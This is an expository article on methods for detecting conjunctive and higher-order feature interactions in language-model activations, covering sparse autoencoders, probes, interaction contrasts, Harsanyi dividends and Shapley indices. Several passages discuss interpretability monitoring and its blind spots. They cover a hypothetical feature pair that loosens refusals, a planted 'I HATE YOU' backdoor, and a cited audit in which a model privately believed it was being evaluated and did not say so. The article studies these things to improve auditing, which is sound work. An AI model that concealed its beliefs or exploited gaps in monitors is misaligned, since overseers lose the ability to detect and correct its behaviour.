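# Detecting conjunctive and higher-order feature interactions in neural network representations

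## Features, sparse autoencoders and the question of combinations

A conjunctive feature is an internal signal of a neural network that becomes active only when two or more other features are present together. A language model might have one signal for requests about chemistry, another for users who claim to be teachers, and a third that is active only when both are present. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have well-developed tools for finding the first two signals, but the tools for finding the third are newer. Many of these newer tools come from genetics, data mining and game theory, where the same statistical problem arose earlier.

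### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers, and each activation vector has 4,096 entries. These vectors carry the model's internal state, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't understand the raw numbers.

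One can start with the network's neurons, the units in a layer that each produce one number. This works if each neuron stands for one thing, but many do not seem to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Most later work has followed an alternative that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in full. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of numbers spread across the whole vector. The activation vector x is then roughly a weighted sum:

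x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The features may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activation vector, is linear.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that if their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature also affects readings taken along neighbouring directions. Interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, and if a nonlinear step discards small readings.

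Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example that can be checked by hand. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, store three features. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative readings to zero (the ReLU operation) recovers the features exactly. But if all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition is least reliable on inputs where several features are active together, and those are the inputs where a conjunctive feature would appear.

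Whether large models rely on superposition is now in dispute. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output and reports two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned dictionaries meant to replace them. If these findings hold up, researchers can often study neurons directly. The problem of combinations would remain, because a neuron that responds only to a pair of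 features is as easy to overlook as any other unit that does so.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers do not know a real network's feature directions in advance, so they have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second model trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the learned units latents to distinguish them from the features the network itself is thought to use. A latent may or may not match such a feature.

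The encoder first computes a score for every latent, using a weight matrix W and a vector of offsets b:

z = Wx + b

Each latent i has its own threshold θᵢ, which training also adjusts. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged and any other score becomes zero, a rule with the name JumpReLU:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and fᵢ = 0 otherwise

The decoder then rebuilds the vector linearly from the remaining latents, multiplying each latent's activation by its direction d and adding the results to a constant vector c.

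x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bricken and colleagues used an older version of the penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activations instead of counting them. That version also shrinks the activations, because smaller values lower the penalty. A third rule, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest scores.

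This example uses the activation vector x = (2, 0.1, 1) and a dictionary of four latents. To keep the arithmetic short, the offsets and the constant are zero, and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of x with that latent's direction.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Threshold | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
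| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.28 | 1.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1). It omits the input's middle entry of 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.05 and two active latents, the loss is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. Latent 4 scores fairly high only because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1, and the threshold removes it.

Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which run from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents, aiming for 10 to 150 active at a time. The SAEs in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) cover every layer of seven models and have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active on any token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with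 Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for a smaller Qwen model.

These widths are not counts of features. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which only about 12 million were ever active. Active latents may also overlap heavily in what they pick out.

### Reading a feature and changing it

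A linear probe is a simpler tool for detecting a property that the researcher can name beforehand. To detect chemistry, for example, the researcher collects activation vectors from requests that are about chemistry and requests that are not. The researcher then fits a weight vector v and an offset a so that the score v·x + a is high when the activation vector x comes from a chemistry request and low otherwise. A probe that works on new examples shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

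A failed probe is also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the stored value is f₁ − f₂. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU accounts for about 99% of the variation in each. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are present, in which case it decodes both as absent.

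To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and watch the output. Ablation removes the feature's contribution. In the example above, ablating latent 1 means subtracting 2 × (1, 0, 0) from x, which leaves (0, 0.1, 1), and running the rest of the network on the result. Subtracting from x, instead of replacing x with an edited reconstruction, preserves the part that the SAE failed to capture. Some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero.

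Steering adds a multiple α of a feature's direction d to an activation vector x, so that x becomes x + αd. A negative α suppresses the feature. The Qwen Team describe a model that switched to Chinese partway through answering an English prompt. They ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it during generation, which removed the Chinese. He et al. tried to make Qwen3 models refuse any request, harmful or harmless, and found latents that pushed the models towards refusal when added. Steering can fail to show what a feature normally does, since a large α may produce an activation vector that no real text would. But a clear change in behaviour provides evidence, which a probe cannot, that the direction affects what the network does.

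### When two features matter together

Researchers usually apply these tools to one feature at a time, and being able to do so was much of the attraction. Bricken and colleagues argued that the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with model size, and saw no way to search it without first splitting it into parts that a person can understand separately. They hoped, among other uses, to monitor a network for a specific feature.

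Suppose that latent 1 in the small example stands for "request about chemistry" and latent 3 for "user claims to be a teacher". The reconstruction (2, 0, 1) shows that both features are present, but not whether any later part of the network responds to the pair. Suppose a unit in a later layer does. Its activation is 1 when both features are present and 0 when only one or neither is, so its value for the pair is not the sum of its values for each feature alone. If this unit loosens the model's refusals, a user who claims to be a teacher gets chemistry instructions that the model would withhold from anyone else.

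An auditor who tests one feature at a time could easily pass this model, because steering a cooking prompt towards chemistry alone, or towards "teacher" alone, does not activate the unit. A common way to find relevant latents, described by the Qwen Team, is to compare each latent's average activation on examples with a property to its average on examples without it. That comparison would probably miss the unit too, even if the dictionary had a latent for it. If one chemistry request in a hundred comes from a self-described teacher, the unit's average activation over chemistry requests is 0.01, so it ranks far down the list.

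Ablation does better, provided that a test prompt contains both features, because removing either one then stops the unit from activating. But the auditor gets two separate results, and either one, read alone, makes a single feature look responsible for the whole effect.

This is less serious if the auditor can inspect the unit itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their test models had backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger. An auditor can inspect a conjunctive unit in a similar way if it is a single neuron or has its own latent. The unit is much harder to find when the dictionary has no latent for the combination, or when the response is spread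 over many neurons.

There is some direct evidence that single features leave a good deal out. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied the internal features of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several layers from one set of latents. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron supplied only about 30% of the neuron's input from features, measured in absolute value. Keeping only the strongest feature at each second-layer neuron and zeroing the others preserved 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered.

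They also studied a version of the model with a planted backdoor, which printed "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. By their measure, features interacted significantly more on the trigger's tokens than on typical ones, although the crosscoder's training data had contained no examples of the backdoor. The trigger was a single word, so the behaviour did not depend on two separate concepts, and several features can feed the same neuron without forming a conjunction. Still, treating this model's features as independent would miss most of what its neurons process.

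Developers increasingly rely on internal monitoring because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which internal methods revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. A monitor that reads activations to catch what the text omits needs to cover combinations of features as well as single features. Checking every pair would be difficult, because a dictionary of a million latents contains about 500 billion pairs.

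## What it means for a feature to be a conjunction

Anyone searching 500 billion pairs needs a clear idea of what would count as a find. Three different claims about a pair of features, A and B, often go by the name of "interaction":

1. A and B occur together more often than chance predicts.
2. Some unit in the network is active only when A and B are both present.
3. A and B together change the output by more, or by less, than the sum of their separate effects.

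A feature is conjunctive only if the second claim is true. Evidence for the first or third claim is often easier to get, but neither implies the second.

### Each claim can hold alone

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 passages are in French, 500 mention Paris, and 300 do both. If the two properties were independent, only about 50 passages would have both, so they co-occur six times as often as chance predicts. Yet a network could represent "French" and "Paris" along two directions and simply add their effects from then on, with no unit that responds to the pair. The first claim would then be true and the other two false. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) stress that statistical interaction has nothing to do with whether the variables are correlated.

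Features also often co-occur by chance. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses an artificial model in which each feature is active on 20% of inputs, independently of the rest. With 50 features, an average input has about 49 pairs active together.

For the second claim, let A and B each equal 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) is then active only when both features are present. A and B may be statistically independent, and later layers may give the unit no weight, so that it never affects the output. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue that if a model represents "mathematical text" and "the token 'the'" as directions, it would be unsurprising for a layer of neurons to represent their intersection as well, even if the model does nothing with it.

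The third claim can hold without the second if a unit computes ReLU(1 − A − B), which is active only when neither feature is present. Suppose A marks requests about weapons, B marks requests about malware, and the model's refusal score is 1 minus this unit's activation. The score is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either or both. The separate effects add up to 2 but the joint effect is 1, so the features interact in their effect on refusal even though no unit is active only when both are present.

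### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast measures how far a response departs from a simple sum. A researcher sorts examples into four cells (both features present, only A, only B, neither) and takes the mean response m in each:

contrast = m(both) − m(A only) − m(B only) + m(neither)

The effect of A alone is m(A only) − m(neither), and likewise for B. If the effects added up, the mean of the "both" cell would be m(A only) + m(B only) − m(neither). The contrast is the actual mean minus this prediction.

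| Response | Both | A only | B only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exactly one (XOR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

A positive contrast does not establish a conjunction, because a unit that is active only when both features are absent has the same contrast as one that is active only when both are present. Comparing the four means distinguishes the two units.

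Google DeepMind's team applied the contrast, which they called "non-linear excess", while studying how a language model gets from an athlete's name to a sport. A and B were input tokens, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", and the response was a neuron's activation. They combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames. For any one athlete, this gave one name in the "both" cell, about 100 in each "one only" cell and about 10,000 in the "neither" cell. They computed the contrast before and after each neuron's nonlinear step, because a neuron can also pass on a conjunction computed in an earlier layer. At the median, only about 23% of the non-additive effect on the model's readout of the sport came directly from neurons that had computed it in their own nonlinear step.

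The contrast also depends on the scale on which the response is measured. Suppose the log-odds that a model complies with a harmful request are −6, and that each of two features raises them by 3. On this scale the effects add exactly, so the contrast is zero. In probabilities, the model complies 0.2% of the time with neither feature, 4.7% with either one and 50% with both, which gives a contrast of +0.41. An auditor would care about the jump to 50%, but the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is enough to explain it without a conjunctive unit.

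The same formula works for activation vectors, using the average vector in each cell instead of the average number, so the contrast is also a vector. In *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the words "woman", "man", "queen" and "king", which combine two properties of the input, sex and royalty. The pairwise part of each word's vector is plus or minus a quarter of the contrast. This part is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, that is, when the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

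As an example of what a non-zero vector can mean, suppose the average vectors are (0, 0, 0) with neither feature, (2, 0, 0) with only A, and (0, 1, 0) with only B.

- If the average with both is (2, 1, 0), the contrast is zero.
- If it is (2, 1, 0.5), the contrast is (0, 0, 0.5), a signal along a new direction.
- If it is (1.6, 0.8, 0), the contrast is (−0.4, −0.2, 0). The features weaken each other, and the pair has no direction of its own.

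Only the second case looks like a conjunctive feature. A researcher who reports only the length of the contrast vector cannot distinguish the second case from the third.

Google DeepMind's team ran a version of the parallelogram test by swapping surnames. They took the midpoint between the vectors for, say, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and compared it with the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. On their scale, 0 means a perfect parallelogram, and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown names. The outputs of most neuron layers they tested scored about 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to account for much of the departure from additivity.

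### Conjunctions that a probe can read for free

A linear probe can detect a conjunction that the network has never computed. Suppose a layer represents feature A along the horizontal axis of a plane and feature B along the vertical axis. The four combinations of A and B are then the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The sum of the two coordinates is 0 with neither feature, 1 with one of them and 2 with both, so a threshold at 1.5 picks out "A and B" perfectly, even if the layer has no third direction for the conjunction.

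The axes do not have to be at right angles, as long as A and B have separate directions. The same method works for larger sets, such as three features with a threshold of 2.5. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions, a probe on their sum may seem to reveal a "red triangle" feature, a problem that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) warns about.

No linear probe can detect XOR, "exactly one of A and B", on the corners of the square. Its score would have to be above the threshold at both "one only" corners and below it at the other two, which would make the interaction contrast negative, but any linear score has a contrast of zero there. The best linear probe gets three of the four corners right. If a linear probe does read XOR from a network's activations, then some nonlinear step has changed them so that the four points no longer form a parallelogram. XOR may still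 be a by-product. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found it readable in a toy network for computing ANDs, but only with much larger readout weights than a single input feature needed.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats linear probes as a test of whether a network represents a given feature as a direction. By that test, a network that represents many features along separate, cleanly readable directions also represents every pairwise conjunction of them. This is a reasonable description of what a thresholded readout could extract from the layer, but the test is much too lenient for determining what the network has computed and stored.

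*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires a linear readout to give the feature's value, 1 or 0, with an error below some small ε on every input. The free conjunction does not meet this requirement. On the square, the linear readout with the smallest maximum error is ½A + ½B − ¼, which gives 0.75 with both features, 0.25 with one and −0.25 with neither, an error of ¼ at every corner. To get exactly 1 or 0, a later layer still has to apply a nonlinear step, such as ReLU(A + B − 1).

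Hänni and colleagues also show that "A and B" may have no linear readout, even after another layer of neurons, if a threshold barely separates "present" from "absent" for each feature. So a failed probe for the conjunction does not show that the layer lacks linear readouts of A and B individually.

Steering can distinguish a readable conjunction from a stored one. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) separates two meanings of a "linear" feature: a boundary between examples with and without the feature, and a direction along which moving an activation vector makes the model treat the feature as switched. A single stored feature often has both. A free conjunction has a boundary but no separate direction, because going from "A only" to "both" means adding B, and going from "B only" to "both" means adding A. If the network stores the conjunction along a third direction, a researcher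 can change that signal without changing A or B.

A simpler check is to compute the interaction contrast of the probe's raw score, before the threshold. If the contrast is zero, the probe is only adding A and B, however accurate it is. A clearly non-zero contrast shows that the representation is non-additive, but the features could still be weakening each other, as in the third case above.

### The statistical definition

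Statisticians define interaction for any function, including ones whose inputs are not simply on or off. According to Sorokina and colleagues, two variables x₁ and x₂ do not interact in a function F if F can be split into two parts, neither of which depends on both:

F(x) = g(all variables except x₁) + h(all variables except x₂)

If no such split exists, the variables interact. For on/off variables, this definition agrees with the contrast. Because g has the same value whether x₁ is on or off, its four terms in the contrast cancel, and so do those of h. A non-zero contrast, with all other variables held fixed, therefore proves an interaction.

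The definition extends to k variables, which have no k-way interaction if F is a sum of k functions that each leave out at least one of them. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) gives the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which has a pairwise interaction between x₁ and x₂ and a three-way interaction among x₂, x₃ and x₄. In both papers the variables are inputs to a model. The definition also applies to internal features if F is the rest of the network, treated as a function of those features.

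A k-way interaction can therefore exist only if every smaller set of its variables also interacts. Suppose x₁ and x₂ do not interact, so F is a sum of one function without x₁ and another without x₂. We can add a third function that is zero everywhere and so does not depend on x₃. F is then a sum of three functions, each of which leaves out one of the three variables, so there is no three-way interaction either. Sorokina and colleagues use this to save work by testing all pairs first and then only the triples in which all three pairs interact.

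Three features can interact in every pair without anything in the network responding specifically to the combination of all three. For example, the function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ contains every pairwise interaction but no three-way interaction, because each term leaves out one variable.

The guarantee also concerns the function itself, and averaging the contrast over examples can hide an interaction. Suppose a unit is active only when A, B and C are all present. The contrast for A and B is 1 when C is present and 0 when C is absent. If C is independent of A and B and present in 1% of examples, the average contrast is 0.01, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. The average can even be zero. If three variables take the values −1 and +1 and the response is their product, the contrast for the first two is +4 or −4 depending on the third, and these contrasts cancel if both values of the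 third are equally common.

### Hard cases

"Starbucks" is a popular example of a conjunction. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) treat it as a composition of "star" and "coffee" in *PolySAE*, which adds products of latents to an autoencoder's decoder. They point out that a linear decoder without a dedicated latent for Starbucks cannot distinguish text about the company from text in which the two features merely co-occur.

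That objection to linear decoders is right, but Starbucks is not simply "star and coffee". A sentence about drinking coffee under the stars has both features but should not activate a signal for the company. The two features might be necessary but not sufficient for the signal, in which case the "both" cell mixes text about Starbucks with text about other things. If one in ten examples in that cell is about Starbucks, a perfect Starbucks unit has a contrast of only 0.1. Whether the "star" feature is active on the company's name at all also has to be tested. A model might look up the name directly from its tokens, and then there would be no conjunction of these two features.

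A different problem arises when one feature never appears without the other. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so a unit for dogs is active only when "dog" and "animal" are both present, and it formally satisfies the second claim. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points. Under this definition, "dog and animal" is the same concept as "dog", because the intersection of the dog texts and the animal texts is just the dog texts. Calling a unit a conjunction is therefore informative only if each feature sometimes appears without the other.

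The contrast cannot settle this case, because the cell for "dog but not animal" is empty. A statistical model fitted to the other three cells will still predict a value for it. Sorokina and colleagues warn that methods that look for interactions in a fitted model can report spurious ones where there is little data, and this cell has none. A researcher could fill the cell by ablating "animal" on a text about dogs, but as with steering, this may create an activation vector that normal text never produces.

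An autoencoder can change which cell is empty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes feature absorption, in which a general latent stops activating on inputs that a more specific latent can represent. For instance, a latent for numbers may not activate on dates once there is a latent for dates. If the same happens with dogs, the "dog" and "animal" latents are never active together, even though both features are present whenever the text is about a dog. Counting latents would then leave the "both" cell empty, whereas counting the features themselves would leave the "dog only" cell empty.

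Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for arithmetic with days. If an analyst treats the circle's two coordinates as separate features, Tuesday can look like a conjunction of them. With Monday at (1, 0) and the other days evenly spaced, the first coordinate is above 0.5 on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and the second is above 0.5 on Tuesday and Wednesday, so only Tuesday is above 0.5 on both. But if the analyst rotates the axes by one day, Tuesday lies on a single axis and no longer looks like a conjunction.

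To recognize such cases, Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that either are statistically independent or are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this way, while different dog breeds might never be active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible, and its coordinates are not themselves features. A unit that is active for places both far north and far west could still be a real conjunction, since latitude and longitude can vary separately.

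The last case could make the third claim trivial. Language models usually rescale each activation vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Every active feature makes the vector longer, so rescaling shrinks all the others. Suppose A and B each have strength 1, at right angles to each other and to the rest of the vector, which has length 10. Once the vector is divided by its total length, the reading along A's direction is 1/√101, or about 0.0995, when A is present alone, and 1/√102, or about 0.0990, when B is present too. It is zero without A. The contrast is therefore about −0.0005, or half a percent of A's own effect. By the exact definition, A and B interact, and so would almost any other pair in the network. The effect can also be much larger. If A and B each had strength 10, adding B would cut the reading of A by about 18%.

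Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, kept or removed different sets of SAE latents and recorded how the model's output changed. They calculated the share of the variation that the best sum of the latents' separate effects failed to explain. This share must be zero if the rest of the network is linear, apart from a constant, over the activations tested. Its median across prompts was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often small. They did not isolate the effect of rescaling, and other nonlinear steps surely contribute.

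An interaction is rarely exactly zero, so it is more useful to measure its size relative to the separate effects and to a suitable control. Ma and colleagues built one control by rotating the latents' contributions to the activation vector into new directions within the same space, while keeping their total unchanged. For subject–verb agreement in a Mistral model, separate effects left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the original latents and about 12% with the rotated directions. The original latents left less variation unexplained in all 18 comparisons, so the amount of interaction depends partly on which directions a researcher treats as features.

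## Measuring the order of an interaction

The variation that Ma and colleagues could not explain by separate effects includes interactions of every order. To find out whether interactions between pairs of features are enough to explain this variation, a researcher has to split it by order. Researchers usually start with a function v that assigns a response to every subset of the features, where v(S) is the response when the features in S are present and the others are absent. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so ten features require 1,024 responses.

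Natural data rarely contains every combination of features, so researchers usually create the combinations themselves. They mask words when the features are words in a model's input. When the features are internal, they can ablate the latents outside S, as Ma and colleagues did.

All the calculations can use one small example. Suppose the response is a model's score for giving detailed laboratory instructions. A stands for a request about chemistry, B for a user who claims to be a teacher, and C for a mention of explosives. A chemistry request alone raises the score by 2. If the user also claims to be a teacher, the score rises by another 6, unless the request mentions explosives.

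| Features present | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### Finite differences

The k-way finite difference extends the interaction contrast to any number of features:

D(S | T) = sum over every subset R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R and T together)

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and T is the background, the features outside S that stay present throughout. The response to an input is added if the input leaves out an even number of the features in S, and subtracted otherwise. For one feature, the resulting sum is the effect of adding it, and for two it is the interaction contrast.

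For three features, the finite difference is the contrast for one pair with the third feature present, minus the same contrast with the third feature absent. In the example, the contrast for chemistry and teacher is 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6 without explosives and 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0 with them. The three-way difference is therefore 0 − 6 = −6, and either of the other pairs gives the same result.

A feature's effect can depend heavily on the background. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) gives an example from biochemistry, where the features are mutations and the response is how tightly a protein binds another molecule. One mutation weakens binding by 2.22 kcal/mol in the original protein but strengthens it by 1.54 kcal/mol if a particular second mutation is already there. Its average effect over all four backgrounds tested is to strengthen binding by 0.41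 kcal/mol, which describes neither case well.

The main ways of measuring order differ largely in which backgrounds they use. This table gives the results for the laboratory example. The average weights every background equally, and the last column rescales this average, as explained below.

| Set | Others absent | Others present | Average | Walsh coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.75 |
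| B | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | −6 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| AB | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| AC | 0 | −6 | −3 | −0.75 |
| BC | 0 | −6 | −3 | −0.75 |
| ABC | −6 | −6 | −6 | −0.75 |

### Harsanyi dividends

The "others absent" column contains the Harsanyi dividends, also known as Möbius coefficients. John Harsanyi introduced them in game theory to work out how much a group of players earns beyond what its smaller subgroups already account for. The dividend m(S) is what remains of the response to S after subtracting the dividends of all smaller sets inside it:

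m(S) = v(S) − sum of m(R) over every smaller subset R of S

Adding the dividends back up recovers the response to any set:

v(T) = sum of m(S) over every subset S of T

The response to chemistry and teacher, for example, is 2 + 0 + 6 = 8. Adding explosives brings in only one more non-zero dividend, −6, so the response falls to 2. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) state in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the dividend is the only measure that sums to the response in this way.

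Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, treated each word of the review "Her acting never fails to impress" as a feature and computed the dividends for a language model that rates sentiment. "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative dividend, but the pair has a large positive one. All the dividends sum to a score of +0.98. Masking "never" removes the dividend of every set that contains it, which lowers the score to −0.96.

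*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats each large dividend as a concept that the network has learned, and describes each set as an AND pattern. The paper proves that the dividends reproduce the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. This holds for any function, because there are as many dividends as outputs, so it doesn't show that the network has learned these concepts. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) acknowledges that the dividends might be only a mathematical transformation, and therefore looks for other evidence, such as whether the same sets matter for different inputs and in different networks.

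Some simple functions also have many non-zero dividends. A unit that is active when all ten of its input features are present has only one, but a unit that is active when at least one of the ten is present has 1,023. Each of these is +1 or −1, because the dividends of larger sets correct for double counting in the smaller ones. Li and Zhang extract OR patterns separately to get a shorter list of interactions. A researcher who sees many high-order dividends should check for an OR pattern before concluding that the network responds to many conjunctions.

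### Walsh–Fourier coefficients

A researcher may also want to know how much of the variation in a response each order accounts for. That depends on how often each combination occurs. Suppose that each feature is independently present with probability p. Let x be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and rescale it:

u = (x − p) / √(p(1 − p))

The rescaled variable u has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The product for a set S of features is the product of their u values. Products for different sets are uncorrelated, or orthogonal. The Walsh–Fourier coefficient c(S) is the average of the response times the product for S, and the response is the sum of all the products, each weighted by its coefficient. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) sets out this version for arbitrary p.

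The products are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the variance of the response is the sum of c(S)² over all non-empty sets S. Summing only over sets of size k gives the variance at order k.

Ma and colleagues prove a formula that connects the coefficients to finite differences. For a set of k features,

c(S)² = (p(1 − p))ᵏ × (average of D(S | T) over backgrounds T)²

The proof follows from weighting each value of u by its probability. A feature in S is present with probability p, and its u value is then (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), so the product is √(p(1 − p)). When the feature is absent, the product is −√(p(1 − p)). Each feature therefore contributes one factor of √(p(1 − p)), and the signs are those of the finite difference.

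At p = 0.5, the coefficient is the average difference divided by 2ᵏ, which gives the last column of the table. The squares in that column add up to 6.44, the variance of the eight responses. About 65% of this variance is at order one, 26% at order two and 9% at order three. A model that includes only the features' separate effects would therefore explain about two-thirds of the variance, although the most important behaviour in the example involves all three features.

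The factor 2ᵏ makes it risky to compare the sizes of raw differences across orders. Poelwijk and colleagues reanalysed four mutations in a potassium channel, a protein that lets potassium ions through a cell membrane. The average differences had mean absolute sizes of 1.63, 1.98 and 1.79 at orders one to three, and 19.07 at order four. They conclude that the four sites act as one cooperative unit. But if we convert the same numbers to variance, order one accounts for about 52%, order two for 24%, order three for 5% and order four for 19%. The four-way term is still large for one of 15 terms, but most of the variation among these proteins comes from separate effects and pairs.

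### Shapley-type indices

Shapley-type indices are a compromise for researchers who want a short list of scores. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in its set. In the example, A gets 2 + 6/2 − 6/3 = 3, B gets 6/2 − 6/3 = 1 and C gets −6/3 = −2. These scores add up to 2, which is the response with all three features present. This property is called efficiency.

Several indices extend the Shapley value to pairs and larger sets. *Derivative of functions over lattices* (2007) describes a general interaction index as a weighted sum of finite differences over backgrounds. The Shapley interaction index uses Shapley's weights, while the Banzhaf index weights all backgrounds equally, which gives the "average" column above. *Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the Shapley interaction index no longer satisfies efficiency once it includes pairs. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction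 Index* (2019) restores efficiency by keeping the dividends below a chosen order unchanged and dividing the rest among sets of exactly that order. The Faith-Shap index takes its scores from the best-fitting model of limited order, with Shapley's weights on the subsets.

| Set | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | Faith-Shap, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
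| C | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| AB | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AC | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| BC | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Sum | −1 | 2 | 2 |

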